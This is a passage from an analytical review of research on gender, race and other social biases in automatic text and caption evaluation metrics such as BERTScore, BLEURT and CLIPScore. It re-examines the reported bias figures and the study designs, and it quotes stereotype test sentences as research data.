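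The resulting sets have 179 pairs for race, 130 for socioeconomic status, 105 for religion, 71 for age and 62 for physical appearance. The race set leaves out nearly two-thirds of the 516 race pairs in CrowS-Pairs, and the paper doesn't explain why. The paper also omits nationality, disability and sexual orientation, which CrowS-Pairs covers.

### The carpenter and the clerk

On the paper's scale from 0 to 100, the two sentences about the desk receive:

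| Metric | "because she needed a desk" | "because he needed a desk" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 70.14 | 38.87 | 31.27 |
| MoverScore | 59.00 | 28.68 | 30.32 |
| BLEURT | 66.06 | 44.85 | 21.21 |
| BARTScore | 71.17 | 61.59 | 9.58 |
| PRISM | 93.64 | 88.73 | 4.91 |

All five metrics give the version with the female clerk the higher score, although the reference doesn't specify the clerk's gender. They also score the stereotyped pronoun higher in the paper's other three examples, one of which has a male chief tipping a housekeeper. But these examples are not typical. BERTScore's average gap over all 396 pairs is 6.99 points, less than a quarter of its gap in the clerk example, and the signed results below imply that many pairs have a gap in the opposite direction.

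The metric's model could produce this gap in two ways. It may associate clerks with women, so that "she" is a closer match for "the clerk". Or it may link "he" to the carpenter and misread the candidate as saying that the carpenter needed a desk. That meaning differs from the reference, so the score would be lower. WinoBias exists because programs make this mistake. Zhao and colleagues found that three of them linked pronouns to occupations more accurately when the right answer fitted the stereotype, by 21.1 points of F1 on average.

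Either route is unfair to the candidate with "he", but the second requires a sentence in which the pronoun could refer to either of two people. Zhao and colleagues describe their sentences as an adversarial test. When they reversed the genders in ordinary documents, one system's F1 fell from 66.4 to 65.9 and another's from 61.3 to 60.3. If metrics behave similarly, the WinoBias gaps overstate the effect in texts with plenty of other clues.

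### Results for six attributes

The paper's main measure of bias is the absolute difference, averaged over the N pairs in a set:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

absolute difference = (1 / N) × sum over pairs of |rescaled score of candidate 1 − rescaled score of candidate 2|

The table gives this figure for each metric with each underlying model the researchers tried. PRISM and BARTScore are used in their usual two-way form. FrugalScore is a small model trained to imitate larger metrics.

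| Metric (model) | Gender | Race | Religion | Appearance | Age | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 2.35 | 2.79 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 1.02 | 2.01 | 3.83 | 3.40 |
| METEOR | 1.08 | 2.79 | 4.08 | 3.41 | 6.03 | 5.46 |
| NIST | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 1.03 | 2.20 | 1.43 |
| chrF | 1.23 | 1.89 | 1.44 | 1.57 | 3.43 | 3.46 |
| BERTScore (DistilBERT) | 8.36 | 1.94 | 6.82 | 4.93 | 5.26 | 7.64 |
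| BERTScore (BERT-base) | 8.73 | 1.24 | 6.20 | 6.36 | 5.68 | 7.66 |
| BERTScore (BERT-large) | 4.39 | 2.30 | 7.87 | 6.07 | 4.64 | 6.85 |
| BERTScore (RoBERTa-base) | 3.75 | 2.27 | 4.08 | 7.82 | 6.63 | 6.21 |
| BERTScore (RoBERTa-large) | 6.99 | 2.59 | 4.63 | 7.94 | 8.23 | 7.40 |
| MoverScore (DistilBERT) | 13.24 | 3.35 | 9.67 | 4.94 | 7.24 | 8.59 |
| MoverScore (BERT-base) | 11.36 | 3.84 | 9.63 | 6.69 | 6.06 | 7.94 |
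| MoverScore (BERT-large) | 6.68 | 4.43 | 10.24 | 8.04 | 6.78 | 8.30 |
| BLEURT (BERT-tiny) | 6.47 | 8.43 | 6.39 | 10.71 | 14.01 | 13.01 |
| BLEURT (BERT-base) | 29.97 | 3.02 | 16.21 | 12.92 | 13.44 | 15.41 |
| BLEURT (BERT-large) | 27.08 | 4.00 | 16.18 | 7.98 | 15.07 | 14.60 |
| BLEURT (RemBERT) | 20.93 | 4.21 | 17.12 | 8.84 | 16.52 | 12.93 |
| PRISM (its own model) | 7.13 | 1.97 | 6.79 | 7.48 | 6.69 | 4.85 |
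| BARTScore (BART-base) | 3.67 | 2.44 | 5.97 | 6.04 | 6.20 | 6.65 |
| BARTScore (BART-large) | 9.47 | 1.67 | 4.70 | 6.38 | 3.83 | 3.47 |
| FrugalScore (BERT-tiny) | 3.20 | 1.39 | 5.96 | 5.27 | 7.96 | 7.12 |
| FrugalScore (BERT-small) | 7.04 | 0.91 | 5.82 | 4.64 | 4.89 | 8.78 |
| FrugalScore (BERT-medium) | 5.73 | 0.93 | 5.57 | 5.07 | 5.02 | 8.09 |

(The *BERTScore is Unfair* preprint and the published version agree on these figures. Both also have a row for PRISM's precision, which the table above omits because five of its six values are identical to those for BERTScore with DistilBERT. This is almost certainly a copying error.)

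The n-gram and model-based metrics differ most clearly on gender, where n-gram metrics score at most 1.23 and model-based metrics at least 3.20. The paper gives a range of 7 to 21 points for the model-based metrics, which fits BLEURT with RemBERT (20.93) but not BLEURT with BERT-large (27.08), which the paper uses elsewhere. BERTScore's gender bias can be 3.75 or 8.73 depending on the underlying model, so a figure reported without naming the model means little.

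The paper's general claim is that model-based metrics are more biased than n-gram metrics on all six attributes. This holds for most comparisons, but METEOR is an exception. Its race gap (2.79) is larger than that of every version of BERTScore, PRISM and BARTScore in the table, and its age gap (6.03) is larger than that of BARTScore with BART-large (3.83). Gender is not always the worst attribute either, since BERTScore with RoBERTa-large has larger gaps for age, appearance and status.

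### Absolute and stereotypical difference

BLEURT's 27 points do not show which candidate it prefers. For gender, an appendix to the paper also reports the stereotypical difference. The paper gives no formula for it, but the description amounts to this:

stereotypical difference = (1 / N) × sum over pairs of (score of the stereotyped candidate − score of the other)

The two figures together show how much of the total gap favours the stereotype. A gap towards the stereotype increases both the absolute and the stereotypical difference, while a gap against it increases the absolute difference and reduces the stereotypical one. The share that favours the stereotype is therefore (absolute + stereotypical) / (2 × absolute), which would be 50 per cent for a metric that favours neither wording overall. In the table, the first two columns of figures come from the paper, and the last is calculated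 from them.

| Metric (model) | Absolute difference | Stereotypical difference | Share favouring the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT (BERT-large) | 27.08 | 7.92 | 65% |
| MoverScore (DistilBERT) | 13.24 | 1.67 | 56% |
| BARTScore (BART-large) | 9.47 | 3.54 | 69% |
| PRISM (its own model) | 7.13 | 1.31 | 59% |
| BERTScore (RoBERTa-large) | 6.99 | 4.43 | 82% |
| chrF | 1.23 | 0.15 | 56% |
| METEOR | 1.08 | 0.11 | 55% |

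The metrics rank differently depending on the measure. BERTScore has the smallest absolute difference of the five model-based metrics but the second-largest stereotypical difference, and its gaps are the most consistent in direction. MoverScore ranks second on absolute difference but fourth on stereotypical difference. Most of the change in its scores when the pronoun changes is unrelated to which pronoun fits the stereotype.

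MoverScore's lean may be partly due to chance. The paper reports no standard errors, but an average absolute gap of 13.24 points implies a standard deviation of at least 13.1, and so a standard error of at least 0.66 for the mean over 396 pairs. If the gaps roughly follow a bell curve, the standard error is about 0.8, which puts the lean of 1.67 only about two standard errors from zero. The true uncertainty is larger, because the same 40 occupations recur throughout the set and make the pairs less independent. The leans of BERTScore, BLEURT and BARTScore are much too large to be explained by chance.

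The remaining n-gram metrics, BLEU, ROUGE and NIST, should show no gap, because neither "she" nor "he" appears in the reference. But each has the same value on both measures (0.10, 0.21 and 0.11 respectively), which can happen only if practically every gap is in the same direction. BLEU's 0.10 adds up to only about 40 points over the whole set, so one or two pairs that differ in some other word could account for it.

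The Fudan researchers defend the absolute difference by arguing that a gap in either direction is unfair to one candidate. This argument is sound when a score determines what happens to a single sentence, as when a translation system uses a metric to pick the best of its drafts. A gap of 13 points can then change which draft is picked, and an equal gain for another sentence does not correct that choice.

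The stereotypical difference is more informative for ranking whole systems, because gaps in varying directions largely cancel over a test set of several hundred sentences, while gaps that consistently favour the stereotype do not. The paper warns that developers will reward and select systems that express a stereotype, and calls model-based metrics "more stereotyped" than n-gram metrics. Only the signed figures can support these claims. They do so for gender, but they are much smaller than the paper's headline figures.

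A model-based metric would also rarely give an absolute difference of zero, even without gender bias, because it scores almost any two words slightly differently. If the reference said only "a desk", the metric would probably give "a blue desk" and "a green desk" different scores. The paper has no control pairs of this kind, so it is unclear how much of the 6.99 or 27.08 points, if any, is due to gender.

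Neither measure identifies a third pattern, in which a metric scores one pronoun higher whatever the occupation. Suppose a metric scores "she" 10 points above "he" for a clerk and 6 points above "he" for a carpenter. Over equal numbers of such pairs, the absolute difference is 8 and the stereotypical difference is (10 − 6) / 2 = 2, but the metric's main fault is that it scores "she" 8 points higher on average. chrF probably has a harmless version of this fault, since "he" also matches the end of "the" and would nearly always score slightly higher. "He" is the stereotyped pronoun in only about half of the pairs, so this advantage would mostly cancel in the stereotypical difference. chrF's absolute difference of 1.23 and stereotypical difference of 0.15 fit this pattern. MoverScore's figures could have the same cause or could reflect gaps with no pattern. The average of "he" minus "she" over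 all pairs would distinguish the two, but the paper does not report it.

### A different scale for every column

The scores rescaled to 0–100 are not directly comparable across metrics or attributes, because the lowest and highest raw scores differ for each metric and each attribute. Suppose a metric's raw scores run from 0.94 to 0.98 on the gender set and from 0.80 to 1.00 on the race set. A raw gap of 0.01 then becomes 25 points for gender and 5 for race.

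Something like this may well have happened. The gender candidates all differ from their references only in having a pronoun in place of a noun, so their raw scores probably lie close together. In the CrowS-Pairs sets, some references lack a single adjective and others a whole phrase, which should spread the scores out. The low figures for race are therefore weak evidence that metrics treat race more fairly than gender. A single sentence with an extreme score would also widen the range and shrink every other gap in its set.

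Comparisons between metrics have the same weakness. BLEURT's gender figure is almost four times PRISM's, but each is a fraction of that metric's own range. Neither figure shows how many places a system would lose in a ranking. Estimating that would require comparing the gap with the difference between two real systems, or the points a metric deducts for a real mistake, such as "chair" for "desk". The share of the gap that favours the stereotype does not depend on the scale, because rescaling multiplies both measures by the same number. BERTScore's 82 per cent and MoverScore's 56 per cent are therefore easier to compare than the two metrics' absolute differences.

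### Pairs that differ in more than the group

For age and socioeconomic status, even the n-gram metrics show gaps of several points. *BERTScore is Unfair* attributes them to the larger changes in wording that these sets required. In an invented example, the reference is "The man left early". Four of the five words in the candidate "The old man left early" match it, as do four of the six in "The very young man left early". Unigram precision is therefore 0.80 for the first and 0.67 for the second, with no stereotype involved. Model-based metrics may also be affected by such differences, so part of their gaps for age and status probably reflects the length and form of the phrases. BARTScore's age gap with BART-large is 3.83, the same as ROUGE's.

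The replacement words can also affect scores for reasons other than stereotyping. If one candidate has "babies" and the other has "adults", the reference "people" is closer to "adults", since writers often use "people" to mean adults. A metric that captures meaning may be right to score "adults" higher. Word frequency can also matter. When Nangia and colleagues tested language models, they compared the probability of the rest of the sentence given the group word, and left out the probability of the group word itself, so that common words would not win merely because they are common. A metric scores the whole candidate, so a rare name such as "Shaniqua" may lose to "John" partly because it appears less often in the model's training data. That would still put texts about people with rare names at a disadvantage, but it would not be evidence of a stereotype.

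The original sentences also have faults. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, inspected four datasets of paired sentences, including CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias, and labelled a random sample from each. They estimate that only 3 per cent of the pairs in CrowS-Pairs are free of the problems they list. For WinoBias, the figure is 38 per cent for pairs where grammar shows whom the pronoun refers to, and 22 per cent for pairs where the reader needs knowledge of the world to tell. All four gender examples in the Fudan paper are of the second kind.

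Some of these problems do not matter for metrics. Blodgett and colleagues object, for instance, that some pairs express no harmful stereotype, such as one about whether a Scottish or an American horse will win a race. A metric should still give both versions the same score, so the pair remains usable, at least for the absolute difference. Blodgett and colleagues also criticize the assumption that an ideal language model prefers the stereotype exactly half the time, but the absolute difference does not rely on that assumption.

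Pairs in which the group word changes the sense are a more serious problem. One reads "Vince was poor / rich so he had very little money". With "rich", the sentence contradicts itself, so a lower score may simply reflect that error. In another, a construction worker's "wheelbarrow" becomes a "wheelchair". Some pairs compare groups of different kinds. Blodgett and colleagues found "poor" replaced by "white" 18 times and "Jew" by "white" 12 times. Others change several things at once, as when "He is Asian and nerdy" becomes "She is white and outgoing". In all of these pairs, the score gap combines the effect of the group with the effect of something else.

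WinoBias has milder faults, including grammatical errors and pronouns that could reasonably refer to either person. In one sentence, a labourer persuades a clerk to give up because "he" or "she" was stronger, which adds a stereotype about strength to the one about occupations.

The Fudan researchers may have removed some of the worst pairs when they shortened CrowS-Pairs, but they kept every pair on religion and all but one on appearance. The dataset's makers now warn on its project page that it "may not be a good indicator" of social bias in language models. The results for gender are therefore more reliable than those for the other five attributes, which come from poorer sentences and smaller sets.

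All the sentences are also short and stand alone, which *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes as a limit of CrowS-Pairs. A single pronoun therefore counts for more in them than it would in a long summary.

### The need for a second pair

Even a flawless pair leaves a question open. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, argue that comparing two groups on one attribute cannot isolate a stereotype, because the model may prefer one of the groups whatever the attribute. They show this with the language model Llama-3.1-8B, measuring the average log-probability per token of a phrase after each group's name:

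| Phrase | After "Boys" | After "Girls" | Boys minus girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| "are good at math" | −3.15 | −2.82 | −0.33 |
| "are bad at math" | −3.26 | −2.78 | −0.48 |

The first pair alone would suggest that the model links girls with being good at maths, and the second alone would suggest the opposite. Subtracting one difference from the other removes the general advantage of "Girls" and leaves −0.33 − (−0.48) = 0.15, which means the model weakly associates boys with being good at maths. When Stepanova and colleagues added the opposite attribute, the direction of the bias changed for 17 to 30 per cent of the stereotypes across nine model versions and four languages.

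They tested language models and not metrics that grade text, but the argument carries over. If a metric scores "she" above "he" for the clerk, it may link clerks with women, or it may score "she" higher in every sentence. The equivalent of the second pair is a sentence about an occupation with the opposite stereotype:

stereotype effect = (score of "she" − score of "he" for the clerk) − (score of "she" − score of "he" for the carpenter)

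WinoBias provides this comparison on average, though not for each sentence. Half of its occupations count as male and half as female, and each is the right answer equally often. A general preference for one pronoun therefore raises the stereotyped candidate's score in about half of the pairs and lowers it in the rest, so the preference cancels out in the stereotypical difference. BERTScore's stereotypical difference of 4.43 points is thus better evidence of a stereotype than a single pair could be, but its absolute difference of 6.99 still includes any general preference.

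CrowS-Pairs is not balanced in this way. In about 85 per cent of its pairs, the stereotyped sentence is about the disadvantaged group, so a metric that simply scored the word "old" higher or lower would appear to favour or penalise stereotypes about old people. For race, religion, appearance, age and status, the Fudan paper reports only absolute differences. These show how much the metrics' scores change with the words for a group, but not which group gains or whether the change depends on a stereotype.

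Adding a second pair would help, but one alternative wording would not be enough. Stepanova and colleagues paraphrased each stereotype several times, split the paraphrases at random into two halves and ranked the stereotypes by strength using each half. Even with the second pair, the two rankings correlated at only about 0.6 to 0.7 on average.

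## Does swapping gender words change the scores of real captions and summaries?

After their association tests, Gao and Wan swapped the gender words in captions and summaries that people had already rated, so that "man" became "woman" and vice versa. They then checked which version of a caption each metric scored higher, and whether the metric's scores still agreed as well with the human ratings.

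### Four rated datasets with the genders exchanged

| Dataset | Candidates | References for each | What people rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | 5,822 captions | 5 | overall quality |
| Composite (its largest part, MSCOCO) | 8,020 captions | 5 | correctness, thoroughness |
| REALSumm | summaries of 100 news articles by 25 systems | 1 | coverage of the content |
| SummEval | summaries of 100 news articles by 16 systems | 11 | coherence, consistency, fluency, relevance |

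Many Flickr8k candidate captions match their images poorly. According to *SPICE* (2016), which introduced the caption metric of that name, people wrote these captions for images in the dataset, and a retrieval program then paired them with images. Composite mixes human-written captions with the output of two captioning models.

Gao and Wan swapped gender words using the list from WinoBias and software that identifies parts of speech, then corrected the results by hand. They changed both the candidate and the reference in each pair. In one Flickr8k pair, the candidate "A woman in a red shirt with her arm raised" became a sentence about a man and his arm, and the two girls in the reference became two boys. A metric without gender bias should give both versions of the pair the same score. The images and articles did not need to change, because none of the metrics in the study uses them.

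Changing gender words in the candidate alone tests whether a metric detects errors. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, changed "Two girls are playing with a doll" to a caption about two boys. The edit makes the caption wrong, so its score should fall. They found that ViLBERTScore, then among the best caption metrics, was not sensitive to the edit.

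### Male and female versions against a neutral reference

To see which version a metric prefers, Gao and Wan kept captions that contain male words but no female ones, and whose references contain no gender words at all. This left 340 captions from Flickr8k and 203 from Composite. The original caption served as the male version and the edited copy as the female version. The table gives the average score of each version and the share of pairs in which the male version scored higher. (Word Mover's Distance is MoverScore's forerunner.)

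| Metric | Flickr8k, male / female | Male higher | Composite, male / female | Male higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 0.339 / 0.325 | 90% | 0.433 / 0.404 | 97% |
| MoverScore | 0.554 / 0.553 | 67% | 0.587 / 0.585 | 83% |
| BARTScore | −4.225 / −4.242 | 50% | −3.458 / −3.564 | 85% |
| BERTScore | 0.898 / 0.898 | 59% | 0.927 / 0.927 | 56% |
| Word Mover's Distance | 0.252 / 0.251 | 66% (25% ties) | 0.303 / 0.299 | 89% (9% ties) |
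| METEOR | 0.095 / 0.092 | 12% (85% ties) | 0.166 / 0.151 | 45% (45% ties) |
| BLEU | 0.072 / 0.072 | 0% (all ties) | 0.157 / 0.157 | 0% (all ties) |

(For BLEURT, BARTScore and Word Mover's Distance, these are the highest scores over the five references. Averaging over the references instead gives 94 and 95 per cent for BLEURT, and 46 and 90 per cent for BARTScore.)

Gao and Wan conclude that model-based metrics clearly favour male captions. BLEURT's results support this on both datasets, but BARTScore's do so only on Composite. The evidence for BERTScore is weak. If the 203 Composite pairs were independent and there were no preference, the share would have a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so 56 per cent is compatible with no preference. The 59 per cent on Flickr8k is about three standard errors above half, but this overstates the strength of the evidence because the pairs are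 not independent. Flickr8k has 5,822 rated captions for 1,000 images (*CLAIR*, 2023), so several captions share the same references.

BLEURT favours the male caption consistently, in 90 per cent of pairs, but the average gap on Flickr8k is only 0.014, about 4 per cent of the male captions' average score. If two captioning systems produced the same 5,822 captions, except that one wrote about men and the other about women in these 340, their average BLEURT scores would differ by about 0.0008 (0.014 × 340 / 5,822). That difference could reorder only systems that were practically tied. When a developer uses BLEURT to choose between two captions for one picture, however, the full gap, 0.014 on average, affects the choice, and it nearly always favours the caption about a man.

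METEOR complicates the contrast between model-based and n-gram metrics. It uses no neural model, yet on Composite it scores the male version higher in 45 per cent of pairs and the female version higher in only 9 per cent. Its average gap of 0.015 is about 9 per cent of the male captions' score, a larger proportion than BLEURT's 7 per cent. The likely cause is its synonym list, because "man", unlike "woman", can also mean a human being of either sex. This usage may also explain part of the neural metrics' preference for male versions, since their models learned from text in which "man" often appears near words for people in general. That part would be a general preference for male words, not a stereotype about what men and women do.

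The choice of captions also matters. All five reference writers left out gender, perhaps because a helmet hid the person's face or the picture showed no person. If many of the pictures show snowboarders or motorcyclists, a metric could favour "man" because it associates those activities with men. The published averages cannot separate this effect from a general preference for "man".

BARTScore's difference between the datasets may have a similar cause. In the version Gao and Wan used, the candidate is the input and the score measures how probable the reference is as output. The word "man" in the candidate can therefore affect the score only by making the words of the reference more or less likely. If a Flickr8k caption describes the wrong scene, it does little to help predict the reference whichever gender it names, and the gaps may favor either gender.

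### Agreement with human ratings after the swap

In the other half of the study, Gao and Wan computed each metric's Spearman correlation with the human ratings before and after the swap. Many captions contain no gender words, so Gao and Wan repeated the calculation on captions whose gender words were all male before the swap (1,685 from Flickr8k and 2,462 from Composite). For summaries, they averaged each system's scores and compared the systems.

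| Metric | Flickr8k, male captions | Flickr8k, all captions | Composite correctness, male captions | REALSumm coverage | SummEval coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 0.586 → 0.560 | 0.608 → 0.599 | 0.722 → 0.705 | 0.722 → 0.685 | −0.118 → −0.218 |
| BARTScore | 0.528 → 0.508 | 0.572 → 0.569 | 0.649 → 0.635 | 0.883 → 0.889 | 0.256 → 0.221 |
| MoverScore | 0.516 → 0.509 | 0.532 → 0.526 | 0.695 → 0.692 | 0.310 → 0.313 | 0.024 → 0.027 |
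| BERTScore | 0.496 → 0.497 | 0.535 → 0.533 | 0.692 → 0.696 | 0.257 → 0.264 | 0.750 → 0.718 |
| METEOR | 0.530 → 0.522 | 0.533 → 0.529 | 0.699 → 0.694 | 0.714 → 0.713 | 0.474 → 0.474 |
| ROUGE | 0.408 → 0.413 | 0.439 → 0.438 | 0.672 → 0.672 | 0.474 → 0.474 | 0.547 → 0.509 |
| BLEU | 0.446 → 0.446 | 0.441 → 0.441 | 0.659 → 0.659 | 0.054 → 0.054 | 0.574 → 0.574 |

(BLEURT and BARTScore are averages over the references here. The ROUGE row shows ROUGE-SU4 for captions and ROUGE-1, which counts single words, for summaries.)

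On the male captions, BLEURT and BARTScore change most, by 0.014 to 0.026, and their scores agree less with human judgments after the swap. BERTScore hardly changes, and its agreement with human judgments rises slightly. METEOR, which is not a neural metric, changes about as much on Flickr8k (0.008) as MoverScore does (0.007), so a change of that size is not evidence of stereotypes in a neural model.

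These changes measure something different from the preference for male captions. If the swap lowered every caption's score equally, the correlation would stay the same, so BLEURT's correlation can fall only if the swap affects some captions more than others. This could happen because BLEURT scores texts about women less accurately or because the editing damaged some captions. Captions that originally had only female words could help separate these explanations. If BLEURT worked better on texts about men, its agreement on these captions should rise when the swap makes them male, but the paper reports results only for the male captions and the whole set.

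On the summaries, the swap affects ROUGE-1 about as much as the neural metrics. Its correlation with coherence falls by 0.038, compared with 0.035 for BARTScore and 0.032 for BERTScore. Gao and Wan examined the summaries whose ROUGE scores had changed and traced the changes to English grammar, because "his" and "him" both become "her". In an invented example, the reference is "Police praised his courage" and the candidate is "Police praised him". Two of the candidate's three words match before the swap, and all three match afterwards because both sentences now contain "her". Swapping in the other direction can remove a match, since two matching instances of "her" can become "his" and "him".

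Neural metrics are applied to the same altered words, so part of their change must come from this too. Gao and Wan acknowledge that the changes may partly reflect how robust a metric is to edits in general. On SummEval, the change in ROUGE-1 suggests that grammar could account for most of the change in BARTScore and BERTScore. BLEURT's falls of 0.100 for coherence and 0.082 for consistency are harder to explain this way, although Vector Extrema, a simple metric based on fixed word vectors, changes even more for coherence, rising by 0.112.

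### Originals against edited copies

In every pair in the preference analysis, the male caption is the original, written by a person or a captioning model, and the female caption is an edited copy. A metric that slightly favours natural wording would therefore appear to favour men. Some edits also produce unusual content, as when a bearded man becomes a bearded woman.

A balanced design would add captions that originally had only female words. Let g be the general advantage of male words and h the advantage of the original version, whichever gender it names. The male score minus the female score is then:

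average gap on originally male captions = g + h

average gap on originally female captions = g − h

Half the sum of the gaps on male and female captions is g, and half their difference is h. BLEURT's gap on the male captions from Flickr8k is 0.014. If its gap on the female captions were also 0.014, h would be zero and the whole gap would be a preference for male words. If it were −0.006, g would be 0.004 and h would be 0.010. Gao and Wan also swapped the female captions, so the comparison needs no new ratings.

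This calculation assumes that h is the same in both directions, which may not be true. In *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024), five native speakers rated gender-edited biographies, and their answers suggested that changing women into men may have made the texts less readable. That study used a different editing method, but word lists are also asymmetric, because "her" can correspond to either "his" or "him".

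Even a reliable h would mix the damage done by editing with the fit between a gender and a scene. Separating them requires a control edit that leaves gender unchanged, such as replacing "man" with "guy". *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a control can matter. A language model changed 14.9 per cent of its answers to medical exam questions when the patient's gender was swapped, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 14.1 per cent it changed when a sentence was merely paraphrased. Answers also changed more often when a paraphrase altered more words, so the control edit should change about as much text as the swap.

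In a balanced test from the same paper, Yang and colleagues took biographies of equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, swapped the gender in each biography, and asked two language models for the person's profession. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, although the answer rarely changed. A balanced design can therefore detect a real but small bias. The models were answering questions rather than scoring text, and nobody appears to have applied the method to BLEURT or BARTScore.

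### Old ratings and few systems

Gao and Wan did not collect human ratings of the swapped texts. They assumed that people would rate them exactly as they had rated the originals. This is reasonable for most captions if we imagine the picture changed to match. It is a weaker assumption for news summaries, because Gao and Wan describe changing nouns, pronouns and possessives but do not mention names. If "David" stays while "he" becomes "she", a reader might well rate the summary as less coherent, and a lower metric score would be justified.

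Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, avoided part of this problem in a study of systems that write summaries. According to *HALF* (2025), they changed first names, pronouns and titles to make a male and a female version of each article, so both versions were edited. They also checked whether the edited articles led to worse summaries than the originals. Collecting new ratings is also feasible, since Sai and colleagues had 15 people judge how much each type of edit changes a text's meaning.

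Another weakness of the system-level results is that they rest on few systems, 25 in REALSumm and 16 in SummEval. With 16 systems, if a metric swaps two systems that are adjacent in its own ranking but ten ranks apart in the human ranking, Spearman's correlation changes by 0.029. Most of the changes on SummEval are therefore about the size that one or two such swaps would produce.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, measured this uncertainty on the same two datasets by repeatedly resampling systems and articles. For ROUGE-2 on SummEval, the 95 per cent interval for Kendall's tau ran from −0.09 to 0.84. BLEURT's fall from 0.722 to 0.685 on REALSumm is tiny compared with the width of that interval, but it could still be real because both figures come from the same systems and articles and so share much of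 their uncertainty. A permutation test, which Deutsch and colleagues recommend for comparing two metrics, could check this. It would repeatedly exchange the original and gender-swapped scores of randomly chosen summaries and count how often a change this large arises by chance. Gao and Wan call BLEURT's change significant but report no test of the difference. The significance marks beside their correlations indicate only that a correlation differs from zero.

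More articles would also help. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, point out that a metric can score summaries of all 11,490 articles in the test set both datasets come from, whereas people rated summaries of only 100. Scoring summaries of all the articles removed about 99 per cent of the variance in the systems' metric scores. The human ratings remain noisy. Rankings based on two random samples of 100 rated articles agreed with each other only at a tau of about 0.8 to 0.85.

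No published study appears to have repeated the swap on these four datasets. The closest later work, by Qiu and colleagues on captions and Zaranis and colleagues on translation, uses different tests. In a small check that edited both versions, *Generalizing Sports Feedback Generation by Watching Competitions and Reading Books* (2026) rewrote 20 pieces of coaching advice with male and with female pronouns. The language model GPT-4o gave both versions the same scores for specificity and actionability, while adding a neutral phrase raised each score by 0.05. The check used only 20 texts and two narrow questions, so it could have missed a preference as small as BLEURT's.

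## Does CLIPScore recognise women and men equally well in images?

CLIPScore uses no reference caption, so its score for "a man who is a nurse" depends partly on how well its model connects the word "man" with the person in the picture. Qiu and colleagues tested this with PAO-EvalBias, a set of 92,049 pictures of people covering 88 professions, 52 activities and 39 objects. Each picture has one caption with the right gender and one with the wrong gender.

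### The right caption against the wrong one

The captions follow fixed patterns, such as "a woman who is a dentist", "a man who is cooking" and "a woman with a salad". The wrong caption exchanges "man" and "woman" and keeps the other words. A metric's accuracy for gender G and concept C (a profession, activity or object) is:

accuracy(G, C) = pictures of G with C where the right caption scores higher than the wrong one / all pictures of G with C

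For a picture of a male nurse, CLIPScore gives a higher score to the caption with "woman" (0.712) than to the one with "man" (0.670), which counts as an error. It makes the opposite error on a picture of a female chef, with 0.629 for "man" and 0.611 for "woman".

This test measures whether CLIPScore is equally accurate for women and men, whereas the tests with neutral references measure whether gender affects the score. A concept counts as biased when the accuracies for women and men differ significantly (p < 0.05). Qiu and colleagues check this with bootstrap resampling, redrawing the pictures at random many times to see how much the accuracies vary by chance. A concept is "woman-biased" if accuracy is higher for pictures of women. The label is easy to misread, because CLIPScore errs more often on pictures of men for these concepts.

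### Biased concepts in both directions

CLIPScore is biased on more than half of the concepts in each category:

| Category | Biased concepts | Higher accuracy for women | Higher accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professions | 51.76% | makeup artist, secretary, surgeon, soldier | miner, engineer, plumber, chef |
| Activities | 61.54% | washing, baking, lifting, driving | praying, fishing, begging, hugging |
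| Objects | 51.28% | necklace, purse, gun, cigar | basketball, whiskey, steak, perfume |

The overall figure of 54.86 per cent is the simple average of the three shares. At this threshold, chance would produce only about nine biased concepts out of 179, so CLIPScore's accuracy differs between women and men for many concepts.

Stereotypes explain some of the examples but not all of them. "Makeup artist" and "miner" lean the expected way, whereas "surgeon", "soldier" and "gun" lean towards women and "perfume" towards men. In the paper's full word lists, 69 concepts have higher accuracy for women and 32 for men. (The lists do not quite match the published shares. They contain 47 professions, 29 activities and 25 objects, while the percentages correspond to 44 of 85, 32 of 52 and 20 of 39.)

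The imbalance suggests that CLIPScore may favour the word "woman". If it gave every caption with "woman" a slightly higher score, accuracy would rise on pictures of women and fall on pictures of men, whatever the concept. To separate this effect from stereotypes, one could compare each concept's gap with the average gap. Suppose accuracy is on average 5 points higher for women. A 6-point gap in favour of women for surgeons would be only 1 point from the average, while a 3-point gap in favour of men for miners would be 8 points from it. Qiu and colleagues plot the accuracies but do not make this comparison.

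### Why n-gram metrics score zero

All five n-gram metrics in the study have a share of biased concepts of 0 per cent, because every reference names the right gender and the right caption always shares one more word with it. This makes the comparison with CLIPScore uneven. A fairer one would give the reference to a model-based metric as well, such as BERTScore or RefCLIPScore, but CLIPScore is the only model-based metric in the test. (Adding CIDEr's score to CLIPScore's also brings the share to zero, since CIDEr reads the gender in the reference.)

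### How the pictures were found

Qiu and colleagues entered the correct captions into Bing, Google Image Search and Pexels and collected 250 pictures for each gender and concept. They added pictures from an earlier bias dataset and from MSCOCO, a standard captioning collection. Annotators then removed duplicates and pictures that did not fit the caption. Two of them agreed closely on a trial set of 100 pictures (Cohen's kappa of 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement), and a single annotator checked each remaining picture.

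This filter probably removed many pictures where the person's gender was hard to see, so CLIPScore may be less accurate on ordinary photographs. It also left uneven numbers of women and men, with 40 female and 620 male mechanics, 6 female and 188 male porters, and, less predictably, 217 female and 119 male truckers.

Accuracy is calculated separately for each gender, so having more pictures of one than the other does not distort it. However, the number of pictures affects which gaps are statistically significant. With 200 pictures of each gender and an accuracy near 90 per cent, a gap must reach about 6 points. For "standing", which has 1,230 pictures of women and 2,558 of men, about 2 points is enough. The share of concepts counted as biased therefore depends partly on how many pictures the researchers collected.

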